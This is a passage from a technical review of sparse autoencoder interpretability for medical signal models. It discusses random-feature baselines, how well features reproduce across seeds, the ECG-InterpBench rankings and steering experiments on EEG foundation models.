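$$d \cdot t = 0.8\,(s \cdot t) + 0.6\,(t \cdot t) \approx 0.6$$

A soft-frozen direction can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If four features start from different directions, each reach a cosine of 0.6 with the same target and fire equally, their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with it, because their random parts partly cancel. The soft-frozen decoder is thus a restricted SAE and not a purely random control.

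Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder cannot find real features, because the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an almost exact match, but a decoder direction could still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, which may be enough for it to fire on the right texts and change the right fact.

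Their own tests with tighter limits help show how much this freedom matters. The table adds the highest cosine a direction can reach with a target perpendicular to its random start, which is $\sqrt{1 - \tau^2}$ for a limit of $\tau$. All rows use the same kind of random start. The fully frozen decoder scores lower on reconstruction here than in the previous table, where its random directions followed the covariance of the model's activations.

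| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a target | Reconstruction ($R^2$) | Probing, 1 feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The causal editing score falls only slightly as the decoder directions are allowed to move less, then drops sharply when they are fixed. A small amount of learning in the decoder seems to be enough for most of the score. This supports the claim that a high score does not require accurate directions, but it also shows that the directions must learn something.

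Probing scores hardly depend on the limit because probing, like automated interpretability, uses only the features' activations. The encoder computes these activations, and it trains freely in every row, so a frozen decoder is a poor control for either score. A frozen encoder is a better control. It scores clearly worse on both measures, though its probing score of 0.638 is still well above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will follow a concept by chance.

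### Scores that separate trained features from random ones

Later work has found larger differences, mostly by testing what features do. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) scored features by the effect of removing them. A trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one and 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one (p = 0.02). The typical direction in the trained dictionary had also moved far from its starting point, with a cosine similarity of 0.23 between the two. Korznikov and colleagues had suggested that SAEs learn mainly by slightly adjusting random directions, because most directions were still near their starting points after 5% of training. That may describe early training better than the finished SAE.

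The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another causal test, in which a language model must work out who receives something in a sentence. SAEs with frozen decoders gave markedly worse control over the model's answers than trained ones.

Random features also do worse in comparisons that include sparsity. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compared trained and random-decoder SAEs on DINOv2, an image model. At one layer, trained SAEs left 10.5% of the variance unexplained with 552 active features, while random-decoder SAEs left 18.5% unexplained with 1,177. Comparing $R^2$ alone would have understated the advantage of training.

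*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested how well features match terms between vocabularies, including biomedical ones. The score averages one divided by the rank of the correct match, so 1 is perfect. SAE features beat random features by 0.10 to 0.13 on the biomedical tasks, and random features did worse than the original representation. However, the random features were at some disadvantage. Their average number of active features matched the SAE's, but a typical input activated far fewer of them, and 11% never fired on the sample used to set their threshold.

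These results count against the strong reading of the random baselines, that SAE training achieves nothing. They don't make the scores on which random features came close to trained SAEs any more trustworthy. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

### Features of the model or features of the data?

Besides using random features within a trained model, researchers can train the SAE normally on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained TopK SAEs on the randomized models.

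In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random models scored about as well on automated interpretability as features from the trained ones, and reconstruction was often similar. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model random noise in place of each word's usual input, interpretability scores fell to near chance. The scores therefore depend on structure in the text, which even a random network can pass on.

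A reply in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results but attributes part of them to the automated scoring method. It also suggests that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. An untrained ECG network would probably still preserve the spacing of heartbeats, and an SAE might turn that spacing into a feature that tracks heart rate. This feature would describe the patient correctly but would not show that the model had learned anything about the heart.

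Other measurements distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas features in random models continued to respond to only one or a few. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared SAEs on the language model SmolLM2-135M and a randomly initialised copy. A measure of how unevenly features contribute to the dictionary's geometry distinguished the two in all ten layers, although the comparison covered only one pair of models.

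### Near-perfect prediction in audio models

Audio models offer a test closer to medical signals because they also process waveforms. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) audited seven frozen audio encoders using SAEs and transcoders. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict the next layer's representation instead of rebuilding the current one.

The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance in the next layer. Yet in Whisper-S, a speech model, Batra and colleagues found no routes between layers whose features were specific to a single class of sound. Across the pairs of layers they examined, the correlation between explained variance and this specificity was only 0.123. If most transcoders predicted the next layer almost perfectly, the narrow range of scores would itself lower the correlation. That would not affect the Whisper-S result, but a speech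 model's features might track aspects of speech that the sound classes do not include.

In the audit, CLAP-HTSAT, a model trained on paired audio and text, concentrated the evidence for a label in about eight SAE features on average, while the speech models spread it over more. When Batra and colleagues corrupted the sound, Whisper-S's overall representation kept roughly the same direction, concealing that the features the classifier relied on had stopped firing. Electrical noise or a loose electrode could cause a similar failure in an ECG model.

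Researchers still often choose an SAE for its high reconstruction. *AudioSAE* (2026) compares three types on audio models and selects BatchTopK because it was slightly better on reconstruction and sparsity. In the artificial data with unequal frequencies, TopK found about five times as many features as BatchTopK, but reconstruction was nearly the same for both and would not have revealed this difference.

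### Controls for a medical benchmark

Duan and Qiu include random features in their tests of accessibility and coverage, but not in their reconstruction test. To measure stability across seeds, they subtract the similarity of randomly paired features, but this baseline does not show how stable a partly frozen SAE would be.

The missing reconstruction control matters most for wide dictionaries. If the 768 coordinates of an ECG representation were independent, the calculation used for the artificial data would give random directions an $R^2$ of about 0.25 at the narrowest width and 0.53 at the widest. Real coordinates are strongly correlated, so both values could be much higher. The trained SAEs' average $R^2$ falls slightly with width, so their advantage over random directions may shrink considerably as width increases, but the size of this change cannot be calculated from the published scores.

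Training all three baselines at one width, for every model, depth and seed, would add 270 runs to the 450 already in the benchmark. The frozen encoder would be the most useful control for accessibility and coverage, which depend only on activations, and the frozen decoder would be the most useful for reconstruction. A soft-frozen decoder with a limit of 0.95 would be stricter than one with the usual 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the gap for each score separately instead of a single pass or fail.

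A benchmark should also include an untrained copy of each ECG model. If the untrained copy's features followed heart rate as closely as the trained model's did, heart rate would be poor evidence of what training had added. Measurements that only the trained model's features followed would be more useful for comparing models. Duan and Qiu could also repeat the artificial test with 768 dimensions, 96 active features and 15,149 training vectors to find how rare a feature can be before their SAEs miss it.

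## Repeating the analysis with other seeds, settings and patients

Random controls can show that an SAE has learned something, but they can't show that a second SAE would learn the same thing. If a feature that tracks QRS duration disappears when someone retrains the SAE with another seed, the feature may reflect the training run more than the ECG model.

### Pairing features from two runs

An SAE's features have no natural order. Feature 17 in one run may correspond to feature 4,302 in the next, so a comparison starts by pairing them. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two features by the cosine between their directions. They can then pair each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other run, or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine.

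Suppose features A and B come from the first run, and C and D from the second. A has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with C and 0.8 with D, while B has 0.8 with C and 0.1 with D. Both A and B are closest to C. The algorithm pairs A with D and B with C because those similarities add up to 1.6, whereas pairing A with C and B with D would give only 1.0.

Most studies count a pair as the same feature if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Some also compare the encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that the encoder and decoder pairings agree given enough training data, provided that every run is approaching the same underlying features. It is not yet known whether this condition holds.

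Two runs can also agree on a region of the space and disagree about the features inside it. Suppose the first run finds one feature for heart rate and one for QRS duration, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second run finds the two 45-degree mixtures from the earlier toy example:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

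The best pairing gives both pairs a cosine of 0.71, so both just pass the usual threshold of 0.7 even though the features differ.

Subspace overlap ignores the choice of axes. Let $u_1, \dots, u_r$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the first run's subspace, and $v_1, \dots, v_r$ the same for the second. A standard definition is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(u_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

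In the example, all four squared products equal 0.5, so the overlap is 2/2 = 1, which means the two runs found the same plane.

### How much of a dictionary changes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They matched features between runs by their encoder vectors and again by their decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matches gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 30% of their features for an SAE with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

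A single run can miss features that a person would find meaningful. One feature that did not reappear fired on definite articles and similar words in legal text. An automated description of it scored 0.91 out of 1, but the feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.27.

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports the only comparable figure here for health records, which is lower still. In that study, 21% of features reappeared across three seeds at a threshold of 0.7. The paper suggests that the model's small size and narrow vocabulary may be responsible, and advises against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

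Wider dictionaries have a smaller share of reproducible features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) retrained SAEs of three widths on a Google text-embedding model and compared only the decoder directions.

| Dictionary width | Active budget | Features matched in a second run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
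| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matched features falls, but their number rises 38-fold. Paulo and Belrose conclude from the falling share that SAEs diverge as they grow. Peng and colleagues argue instead that the model has a fixed set of true features, and that larger SAEs recover the most common ones first. As evidence, they found that about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in every larger SAE they trained. In their larger SAEs, features that fired more often were much more likely to persist in this way. If they are right, a larger SAE would have more features that researchers can rely on, but a feature picked at random would be less likely to be one of them. Rare findings would be the most likely to lack a reliable feature.

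The training recipe can matter as much as the width. Two groups studied the same layer of the small language model Pythia-70M. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of features returned in both of two other runs when the active budget was 64. The share was 56% with a budget of 128 and 3% with a budget of 256, partly because most features in the SAEs with the largest budget hardly ever fired. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of features in standard SAEs reached a decoder cosine of 0.7. These SAEs had dictionaries twice as wide as those of Lim and colleagues, and the amount of training may also have differed. In Lim and colleagues' runs, 15% of the features that could be classified as stable or unstable were stable after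 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. A stability figure such as 30% therefore depends on the SAE recipe as well as the model.

### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. With a budget of 64, they found that 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

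Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for the unstable features firing less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones. However, a small average effect is weak evidence that a feature is unimportant in medicine, where a rare finding can be vital.

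Although individual unstable features did not reappear in other runs, the main directions of variation among the unstable features from one run described those from other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run described the plane with different axes, as in the 45-degree example.

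This may not explain all the instability in GPT-2, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it does. The unstable features in GPT-2 occupied the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, which constrains them far less than a plane would. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60%.

They also compared types of SAE at the same dictionary width.

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
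|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activation | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones at similar sparsity, but the table shows that ReLU SAEs reconstruct less accurately. BatchTopK, the type used in ECG-InterpBench, is no less stable than TopK, even though it found far fewer true features in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. Stability therefore can't show which type finds more true features, because every run can make the same mistake.

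Unlike automated interpretability, stability distinguishes a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply.

### Training for stability

Jedryszek and Crook propose adding a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights to the training loss. Among features still alive after training, the penalty raised the share that reappeared across three seeds under a strict test from less than 2% to about 35%. But it also killed about 90% of the dictionary: with a budget of 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. The number of reproducible features therefore rose less sharply, from at most about 330 to about 600.

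Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from choosing a smaller dictionary, which fits the results on width. They could have tested this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features, but did not. They also did not measure reproducibility for BatchTopK, where the penalty affected the features differently, so the penalty's value for the ECG SAEs is unknown.

Another option is to train several SAEs, pool their features and keep those that recur most often. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way and, after brief further training, recovered nearly the original reconstruction quality. Lim and colleagues need only one training run to screen features, using six statistics that distinguish stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single statistic was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features with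 closer neighbours were more stable, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

### Seed stability in the ECG models

For each ECG model, depth and width, Duan and Qiu take up to 256 of the most active features from each of three runs and use the Hungarian algorithm to pair them across runs. They also compare the subspaces these features span. The table shows the results for their second set of patients, from MIMIC-IV-ECG.

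| Model | Matched cosine | Subspace overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM | 0.378 | 0.702 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.366 | 0.718 |
| ST-MEM | 0.348 | 0.760 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.340 | 0.748 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.323 | 0.762 |
| CSFM | 0.293 | 0.778 |

On PTB-XL, ECG-FM again has the highest matched cosine (0.371) and CSFM again has the highest subspace overlap (0.757). Duan and Qiu conclude that the subspace is the more stable unit for interpretation. The raw numbers make the difference look larger than it is, because even unrelated subspaces of this size overlap a good deal.

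To see how much, take any direction of length 1 in the first subspace. If the second subspace is random, the direction's squared length spreads evenly on average over 768 perpendicular axes, of which the second subspace contains 256. The expected share inside it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac{256}{768} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Duan and Qiu report a "normalized overlap" without giving its formula. If they use the definition above, their scores lie 55 to 67% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If they take its square root, which is also reasonable, chance is about 0.58 and the scores lie only 30 to 47% of the way. Both calculations define chance as the overlap between random subspaces. Real SAEs concentrate on high-variance directions, so two of them could overlap by more than a third even if they agree only on which directions have high variance.

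The baseline for the matched cosine is also too low. Duan and Qiu subtract a floor found by pairing the selected features at random 100 times. Random pairs have an average cosine near zero if the directions are well spread, but the Hungarian algorithm searches for high cosines and will find some by chance even between unrelated sets. I estimate that matching two unrelated sets of 256 directions would give an average cosine of about 0.10 if the directions were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, and about 0.34 if they were confined to the same 60. The second figure is in the middle of the ECG results. The ECG representations are strongly correlated, so the true chance level is probably above 0.10, but the published scores do not show by how much.

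Two better baselines exist. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary and paired the features again, and no pair reached 0.7. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* includes SAEs trained on random data with the same variances and correlations as the real representations. The second baseline would suit the ECG models better because it preserves the concentration of variance, which a random rotation destroys.

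An average cosine also doesn't show how the individual values are distributed. Paulo and Belrose found separate clusters of close and poor matches on Pythia. If close matches in the ECG models averaged 0.95 and poor ones 0.10, an overall average of 0.34 would mean that about 28% of the features had returned. But the average could also be 0.34 if every pair had a cosine near that value and no features had returned. Reporting the share of pairs above 0.7 would distinguish these cases.

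The restriction to 256 features may make the dictionaries look less reproducible than they are. A feature that ranks 250th by activity in one run may return in the next and rank 260th. It is then left out of the comparison, and the algorithm matches the original to a different feature. If every feature returned perfectly but only 60% of those selected in one run were also selected in the next, the matched cosine would be around 0.64 instead of 1. The problem is probably worse in wide dictionaries, where 256 features are under 3% of those in use, compared with about a third at the narrowest width. But very active features may be more reproducible than the rest, which would raise the score.

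Short training may also have caused the low cosines. Each ECG SAE trains on about two million vectors, counting repeats, which is a twenty-fifth of the smallest amount Lim and colleagues tested. The SAEs trained on MIMIC-IV-ECG had more than four times as many different records as those trained on PTB-XL, but the same number of training steps, and ECG-FM's score hardly changed. Training for longer on more vectors would be a fairer test of whether the features are inherently unstable.

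The two stability scores, matched cosine and overlap, rank the models in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.94. This may be because some models have most of their variance in a few directions. Every run would then find the same subspace but could divide it along different axes. CSFM and HuBERT-ECG, which have the lowest matched cosines and the highest overlaps, are also among the easiest models to reconstruct.

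### Model rankings under other settings

A ranking of models can stay similar when the analysis is repeated, even if individual features do not. Duan and Qiu measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Six models form 15 pairs, so one reversed pair gives $\tau = (14 - 1)/15 = 0.87$. Two reversed pairs give 0.73, three give 0.60 and four give 0.47.

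They compare the rankings across all five dictionary widths. They also test a second sparsity rule at the middle depth. Under this rule, the budget of active features grows with the dictionary, from 12 at the narrowest width to 384 at the widest, instead of staying at 96.

| Score | Between widths: median $\tau$ (lowest) | Between sparsity rules: median $\tau$ (lowest) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.87) |
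| Clinical accessibility | 0.73 (0.73) | 0.73 (0.60) |
| Coverage | 0.73 (0.60) | 0.87 (0.47) |

The reconstruction ranking is very robust. The accessibility ranking typically has two reversed pairs. This may matter little, because ECG-FM and CARDIAC-FM are almost tied, and so are CSFM and HuBERT-ECG. Coverage is the least dependable of the three, as expected, because it changes whenever a correlation crosses 0.20. Duan and Qiu do not report $\tau$ for the two seed-stability scores.

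### Other patients

For the replication, Duan and Qiu trained another 450 SAEs on 100,000 ECGs from 48,491 patients in MIMIC-IV-ECG. They used the same models, depths, widths and seeds, but tested seven clinical measurements instead of 49. The seven were heart rate, QRS duration, two other time intervals and the heights of three parts of the trace. The table gives each model's rank on PTB-XL followed by its rank on MIMIC-IV-ECG.

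| Model | Reconstruction | Clinical accessibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-ECG | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 5 → 4 |
| ECG-JEPA | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 1 |
| CSFM | 3 → 3 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 6 |
| ECG-FM | 4 → 6 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 5 → 5 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| ST-MEM | 6 → 4 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 5 |

With different patients, HuBERT-ECG again led on reconstruction and ECG-JEPA on accessibility (0.324). The full rankings agreed less closely, with $\tau$ at 0.60 for reconstruction and coverage and 0.73 for accessibility. The bottom three models on reconstruction finished in reverse order, so changing the patients changed that ranking more than any change of width did.

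ECG-JEPA overtook CARDIAC-FM on coverage, 78% to 67%. Each of the seven measurements accounts for 14 percentage points, so the lead is smaller than one measurement. It is also unclear whether the new patients or the shorter list of measurements caused the change. Scoring the PTB-XL SAEs on the closest equivalents of these seven measurements would help separate the two explanations.

The replication doesn't test whether the same features appear in both sets of patients. Duan and Qiu trained new SAEs and chose new features for each measurement, so ECG-JEPA could lead in both sets through entirely different features. Peng and colleagues did compare features for text, and found that 26 to 59% matched between SAEs trained on different collections, while the collections' principal components mostly failed to match at all. Someone could run the same test on the PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG dictionaries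 without training anything new.

### What should be reproducible

Whether a feature must reappear with other seeds should depend on the claim. A hospital that wants to use one feature as a detector can keep the SAE's weights and test that feature on new patients. The detector works equally well whether or not another seed would have produced the feature. Reappearance matters if someone claims that the ECG model itself represents the concept as a distinct part, because another run may divide the same information differently.

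Matching by direction is only partial evidence for such a claim. Lim and colleagues found that matched features on Pythia-70M mostly fired together, with a median correlation of 0.90, which is good enough for many uses of a detector, but editing a model is more demanding. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* removes a feature from an image model, then instead removes its match from an SAE trained in another run, and compares the changes in the model's output. A pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width, and none did when the second SAE had random directions.

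The same error, measured at the layer where the edit takes place, has a simple formula:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two features' directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations across inputs, and $r$ is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. If the activations are exactly proportional ($\rho = 1$), the lowest possible error is $1 - c^2$, which is 0.51 at the usual threshold of $c = 0.7$. The error can fall to 0.25 only if $c$ is at least 0.87. The usual threshold is therefore too low for identifying features that are interchangeable in an edit.

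A reproducible subspace is enough for some purposes, such as removing information about the recording device, because the individual directions don't need names. But large subspaces can easily be reproducible. The whole 768-dimensional space overlaps perfectly with itself, and principal component analysis of a fixed set of records gives the same first 256 components every time, without any SAE. Subspace overlap would be more informative for small groups of features that relate to one clinical concept.

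A reproducible ranking helps someone choose between ECG models, and the evidence here is reasonably good for the models that rank highest on reconstruction and accessibility. This evidence does not support interpreting any particular feature.

For clinical claims, I think the most useful test lies between these options. For each measurement, researchers could take the best feature from each seed and correlate the features' activations on the same test patients. A high correlation would mean that the measurement has a reproducible detector, even if the rest of the dictionary differs between seeds. If the correlation were low but accessibility stayed high, every run would contain a usable feature, but not the same one. The health-record study describes something similar. Its main findings appeared stable across the runs examined even though the features behind them changed, but it did not measure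 how stable the findings were.

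## Changing features inside EEG and ECG models

A feature can reappear with every seed and still have no effect on a model's predictions. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the representation and measure the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) does this for three EEG models, using recordings from 3,036 children and adults. About 30% of the recordings are abnormal, and three quarters of those contain epileptiform discharges, the brief sharp waves associated with epilepsy.

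| Model | Pretraining task | Hours of data | Coordinates | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM | Match brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals from the same sleep recording | 585,000 | 128 | 3 |
| REVE | Fill in hidden stretches of EEG | 60,000 | 512 | 22 |
| LaBraM | Predict the spectrum of hidden stretches of EEG | 2,500 | 200 | 12 |

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues fine-tuned each model to classify EEGs as normal or abnormal, then trained TopK SAEs on every layer. Their SAEs therefore describe models adapted to one clinical task, whereas ECG-InterpBench uses its ECG models as released. The EEG SAEs have dictionaries 1 to 64 times the number of coordinates in each vector, which covers about one second of EEG.

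### Replacing a layer with its reconstruction

The substitution test measures functional faithfulness, which ECG-InterpBench does not measure. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues replace one layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the network as usual, and check how well they can still separate normal from abnormal EEGs in patients outside the training set.

| Model | AUROC, original | AUROC with reconstruction (mean over layers) | Largest fall at any layer |
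|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.005 |
| REVE | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.006 |
| LaBraM | 0.939 | 0.933 | 0.017 |

The falls are no larger than the usual variation between groups of test patients. The SAEs evidently keep what this task needs. (The paper's text describes scoring with the model's own classification head, but its captions describe a separate linear probe.)

However, for a single yes/no task, a linear classifier at the last layer depends on the representation only through one weighted sum of its coordinates. A reconstruction that kept this sum and replaced everything else with its average would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though in SleepFM it could lose 127 of the 128 dimensions. If all dimensions had equal variance, its $R^2$ would be only 1/128, or about 0.008.

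Averaging makes the test even easier to pass. LaBraM produces 1,140 vectors for each 60-second window, and the classifier receives their mean. If the SAE's errors were independent, averaging would shrink them about 34-fold. AUROC also depends only on the ranking of patients, so some patients' scores could change considerably without affecting it much.

Substituting the reconstruction at an early layer is a harder test, because the remaining layers have to process it. REVE's small losses at all 22 layers are therefore better evidence of faithfulness than any result at the last layer. A stronger test would use several tasks that need different information, such as predicting sleep stage, age and seizure type, and report how much each patient's prediction changes. It would also measure how much of the AUROC an untrained dictionary of random features preserves.

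### Separable, entangled and dead features

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues compare the features with five labels: abnormality, age group, sex, psychiatric medication and antiseizure medication. They call a feature separable if it follows a single label, entangled if it follows several, and dead if it is inactive or uninformative about the labels.

This definition of "dead" is broader than the usual one. A feature that reliably detected sleep spindles (short bursts of rhythmic activity during sleep) could count as dead because none of the five labels describes them.

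Whether a feature counts as "entangled" also depends on the patients. Suppose half of 3,000 patients are older, and 40% of the older patients have abnormal EEGs, compared with 20% of the younger ones. A feature that fires for all the older patients and no others detects only age. But a statistical test would also link it to abnormality, because abnormal EEGs are twice as common among the older patients, a difference of about 12 standard errors. With enough patients, even a weak correlation between two labels can make a clean feature look entangled.

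For each layer, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues favour the dictionary width at which the share of separable features most exceeds the share of dead ones. A width of eight times the number of coordinates was best for 15 of REVE's 22 layers and two of SleepFM's three, but for only three of LaBraM's twelve. They acknowledge that changing a separable feature to alter one concept can still damage others, and they test this by steering.

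### How the steering test works

The test tries to remove one concept, the target, while leaving another intact.

1. Fit a linear classifier for the target concept on the layer's original coordinates. Its weights define a concept direction.
2. Rank the SAE's features by how closely their own directions align with the concept direction, ignoring the sign.
3. Choose a group of patients to steer towards, such as those with normal EEGs, and compute each feature's average activation in that group.
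4. Clamp a share $f$ of the features to these averages, starting from the top of the ranking, and rebuild the representation.
5. Score the result with two frozen linear probes, one for the target and one for the off-target concept. Repeat for values of $f$ from 0 to 1.
6. Do the same with the features in random order, and subtract the result.

The off-target concept is age when the target is abnormality, and abnormality in every other case. If $A_{\text{off}}(f)$ and $A_{\text{target}}(f)$ are the two probes' AUROCs, the selectivity of an ordering is the area between their curves:

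$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \big(A_{\text{off}}(f) - A_{\text{target}}(f)\big)\,df, \qquad \tilde\Delta = \Delta_{\text{ranked}} - \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{\text{random}}\big]$$

The second quantity, $\tilde\Delta$, is the excess selectivity. Here is an invented example with only three values of $f$.

| Share clamped | Target, ranked order | Off-target, ranked order | Target, random order | Off-target, random order |
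|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In ranked order, the gaps between the probes are −0.05, 0.20 and 0. Joining them with straight lines gives an area of 0.0875. In random order, the gaps are −0.05, −0.04 and 0, and the area is −0.0325. The excess selectivity is therefore 0.0875 − (−0.0325) = 0.12. If the ranked clamping had also pulled the off-target probe down to 0.62 at the halfway point, the excess selectivity would be only 0.03.

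Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call an intervention a "wrecking ball" when it damages both concepts and the score is near zero. But the score can also be near zero when clamping damages neither concept, for instance because other features carry the same information. In the example, ranked AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.84 at the halfway point would give an excess selectivity of zero. Studies therefore have to report the curves along with the score.

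### Age and pathology

The results fall into three groups.

- **Encoded and steerable:** abnormality and age in SleepFM's second and third layers, and antiseizure medication in LaBraM's last layer.
- **Encoded but not steerable:** abnormality in the REVE layers that the study highlights, psychiatric medication in SleepFM's first layer and age in LaBraM's fourth. In the last two cases, clamping damaged both concepts.
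- **Weakly encoded:** sex in all three models. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues apply this label when the probe's AUROC is below 0.7 before any clamping, which leaves little for steering to remove.

They conclude that some clinical concepts, including age and pathology, are so entangled that suppressing one necessarily corrupts the other. The entanglement could come from the patients, the EEG model or the SAE. EEGs change with age, and if abnormal recordings are more common at some ages, a good probe for abnormality will partly use age. Removing age should then lower the probe's score, even if the model represents the two separately. But the patients cannot be the whole explanation, because on the same recordings, age was steerable in SleepFM but not in LaBraM's fourth layer.

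The SAE could be responsible for some of the difference. A dictionary with too few features might have a single feature for slow waves in older patients instead of separate features for slow waves and age, and clamping it would change both. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues steer at one chosen width per model, so their results do not show whether the SAE merged the concepts or the model itself entangles them. Their rule for choosing the width also penalises dead features, which may favour dictionaries that are too narrow to separate the concepts. Repeating the steering at several widths on the same layer would help distinguish these explanations. If selectivity rose with width, the narrower dictionary had probably merged the concepts.

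A separate check is whether a model's predictions contain more than age. Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied SleepFM's successor in *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*. When the model received age, sex and body mass index along with the sleep recording, it predicted the later onset of 188 conditions well in two health systems. For 133 of them, the recording added significant information to those three facts. The predictions for those 133 conditions are therefore more than estimates of age, although this doesn't show that the model stores age separately.

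### Turning a changed representation back into a spectrum

To make the effects of steering readable, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues train a small network, the spectral decoder, to estimate the EEG's frequency spectrum from the representation. The decoder recovers amplitudes well, with an $R^2$ between 0.77 and 0.82 for the three models, but it cannot recover phase, the position of each wave in its cycle.

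In one example, an abnormal adult EEG is steered towards normal in SleepFM's second layer. The EEG has too much slow activity (delta and theta waves) and a weak alpha rhythm, the rhythm of about 8 to 12 Hz typical of relaxed wakefulness. Clamping 164 of the 1,024 features reduces the slow activity, restores the alpha peak, and brings the decoded spectrum within the normal range across 0.5 to 45 Hz.

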